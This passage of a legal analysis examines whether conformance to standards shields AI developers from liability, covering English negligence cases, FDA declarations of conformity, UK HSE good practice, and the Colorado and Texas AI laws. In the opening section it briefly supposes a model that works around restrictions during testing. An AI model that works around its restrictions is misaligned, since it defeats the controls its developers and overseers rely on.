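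English courts give established practice slightly more weight. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), the judge said that an employer may follow a recognised practice that has worked for a substantial period without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it is clearly bad. The developer of a new kind of AI agent cannot point to such a period.

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), knitwear workers had suffered hearing damage from noise below the 90 decibels given in an official code from 1972. The UK Supreme Court held that ordinary employers could rely on the code until the late 1980s, but that two large companies had to act earlier because they better understood the danger. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that has seen its model work around restrictions during testing would gain little legal protection from complying with a general standard that doesn't mention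 such behaviour.

### How the FDA uses declarations of conformity

For medical devices, conformance can replace some of the evidence a regulator would otherwise ask for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of standards it recognises. A manufacturer that signs a declaration that its device meets one of them usually doesn't have to submit the supporting test data. The list has included the latest edition of the risk management standard ISO 14971 since December 2019, according to *FDA Recognizes New Version of ISO 14971* (Mezher, 2020).

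The manufacturer makes the declaration itself, although an outside laboratory may have done the testing. FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) describes what makes the declaration credible. The manufacturer must meet every requirement of the recognised standard, with no deviations, and keep the records. The agency can ask for the underlying data at any time. It is illegal to falsify a declaration or to sell a device that doesn't fully conform to the declared standard. A company usually risks much less by exaggerating its conformance in a press release than by doing so in a declaration.

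These rules work best for standards with a measurable result. In the declaration, the manufacturer attests that it has done all the testing on a finished or final device, according to FDA slides. A laboratory can test whether a heart monitor shocks its user. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to identify known and foreseeable hazards, but no laboratory test can confirm that it has found them all.

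A declaration of conformity doesn't end the FDA's review, because conformance generally satisfies only part of a submission and a device may raise safety questions that no recognised standard covers. The agency also finds that manufacturers make avoidable mistakes. They cite an edition it doesn't recognise, overlook that it recognises only some clauses of a standard, or use a standard meant for another type of device. A buyer can check for the first two mistakes in the FDA's public database of recognised standards.

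For AI devices, the FDA has proposed asking for much more. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends that submissions describe the device, provide evidence of its performance and include plans for managing risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The draft covers the device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale.

Suppose a company makes software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Most of the positive scans in its training data came from patients who already had a drain in their chest, and the model has learned to detect the drain. The company's risk management team follows ISO 14971 and lists missed diagnoses as a hazard, but doesn't think of this cause. A declaration of conformity wouldn't reveal the problem, but separate test results for treated and untreated patients would, because the software would do badly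 on the untreated ones, who need it most.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft and isn't yet FDA policy. In July 2026 the agency's page for it was still marked "Not for implementation", and an FDA list of planned guidance puts the final version on its "B-list". Even final guidance wouldn't be binding. A manufacturer that says it "meets the FDA's AI guidance" is therefore claiming to have followed a draft, although the tests behind the claim may be worth reading.

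### British good practice and novel technology

When a risk is familiar, British employers can be fairly confident of meeting their legal duties if they follow recognised standards. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires them to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in most workplaces, describes this as reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Its inspectors usually judge this by comparing the employer's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law when applied properly in the right circumstances. These standards can come from HSE's own guidance or from bodies such as the British Standards Institution.

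An Approved Code of Practice has a stronger legal effect than ordinary ISO and IEC standards. If an employer on trial ignored a relevant part of the code, the court must treat that point as proved against the employer unless the employer complied with the law in some other way.

Good practice mostly concerns controls, such as machine guards or paint shop ventilation. Its writers have learned from years of accidents which hazards matter, so an employer who follows it benefits from other people's work in identifying hazards. A company that puts a standard guard on a standard saw may be protected from a hazard missing from its own risk assessment. This is probably the best argument for relying on conformance, but it applies only to technology old enough for the accidents to have happened.

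For high hazards and for complex or novel situations, HSE advises building on good practice with more formal methods, including cost-benefit analysis. HSE also expects employers to assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to apply suitable controls, including against cyber threats. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone wouldn't meet that expectation.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a British depot uses the self-driving truck, and the ten-second gap has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a worker each year for 20 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, closing the gap is worth about £40,000 (0.001 × 20 × £2 million). A £60,000 fix costs more than that, but not grossly more, so the employer should probably pay for it.

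The employer can make this calculation only after somebody has noticed the gap. Regulations from 1999 cover that earlier step by requiring a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. Employers don't have to anticipate risks that nobody could foresee, which makes the British position similar to Article 9 of the EU's AI Act. Under MIL-STD-882E, a Pentagon official can formally accept a remaining risk. HSE doesn't make that decision for British employers, who stay responsible for showing that they did everything reasonably practicable.

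### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since repealed and replaced, would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination. Companies could have demonstrated that care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) or, according to LawFuel, with ISO/IEC 42001. The Act would also have given a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation while otherwise following such a framework.

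None of this took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the Act was due to start. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists other removals, including the risk management programme, the annual impact assessments and the defences.

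The law that replaced Colorado's AI Act focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A supplier that still advertises its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a defence under the original Act is relying on a repealed law.

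### The defence in Texas

Texas's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, and it mentions risk frameworks. How much protection these frameworks give depends on how one reads a single awkward sentence in the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

Section 552.105(e) provides that a defendant "may not be found liable" in two situations. One is that somebody else used the defendant's system in a prohibited way. The other is that the defendant "discovers a violation of this chapter" through one of four routes:

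- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes there has been a violation
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- "an internal review process", if the defendant "substantially complies with" a suitable risk framework

A suitable framework is either the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, which supplements NIST's main framework, or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems". ISO/IEC 23894 would probably qualify, but because it contains only guidance, a court would have to decide what substantial compliance with it means.

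The grammar of the Act supports reading compliance with a framework as a defence only when the company discovered the violation through an internal review. On that reading, a company that found the same violation by red-teaming wouldn't need a framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) instead presents compliance as a defence in its own right.

The two readings lead to different results when a company's review misses a violation. Suppose a manager deliberately sets a recruitment tool to reject applicants over 50. The company follows NIST's profile, but its internal review doesn't notice the setting, and the state attorney general finds it first. On DLA Piper's reading, the company escapes liability because it followed the framework, while on the narrower reading it has no defence under the framework clause because its review found nothing. The narrower reading would reward companies for what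 their reviews uncover, which is much closer to rewarding coverage.

The defence applies to few cases, because most of the Texas Act's prohibitions for private companies require intent, such as an intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. A recruitment tool that marks down gaps in employment because of a pattern nobody noticed in its training data would probably not break the Act, even if it harmed thousands of parents. The Act specifies that unequal results alone don't prove an intent to discriminate. A company therefore wouldn't need this defence for most of the hazards that a diligent team is most likely to miss.

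The Act also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they followed a framework, unless the attorney general shows otherwise. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. If a violation can't be corrected, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000.
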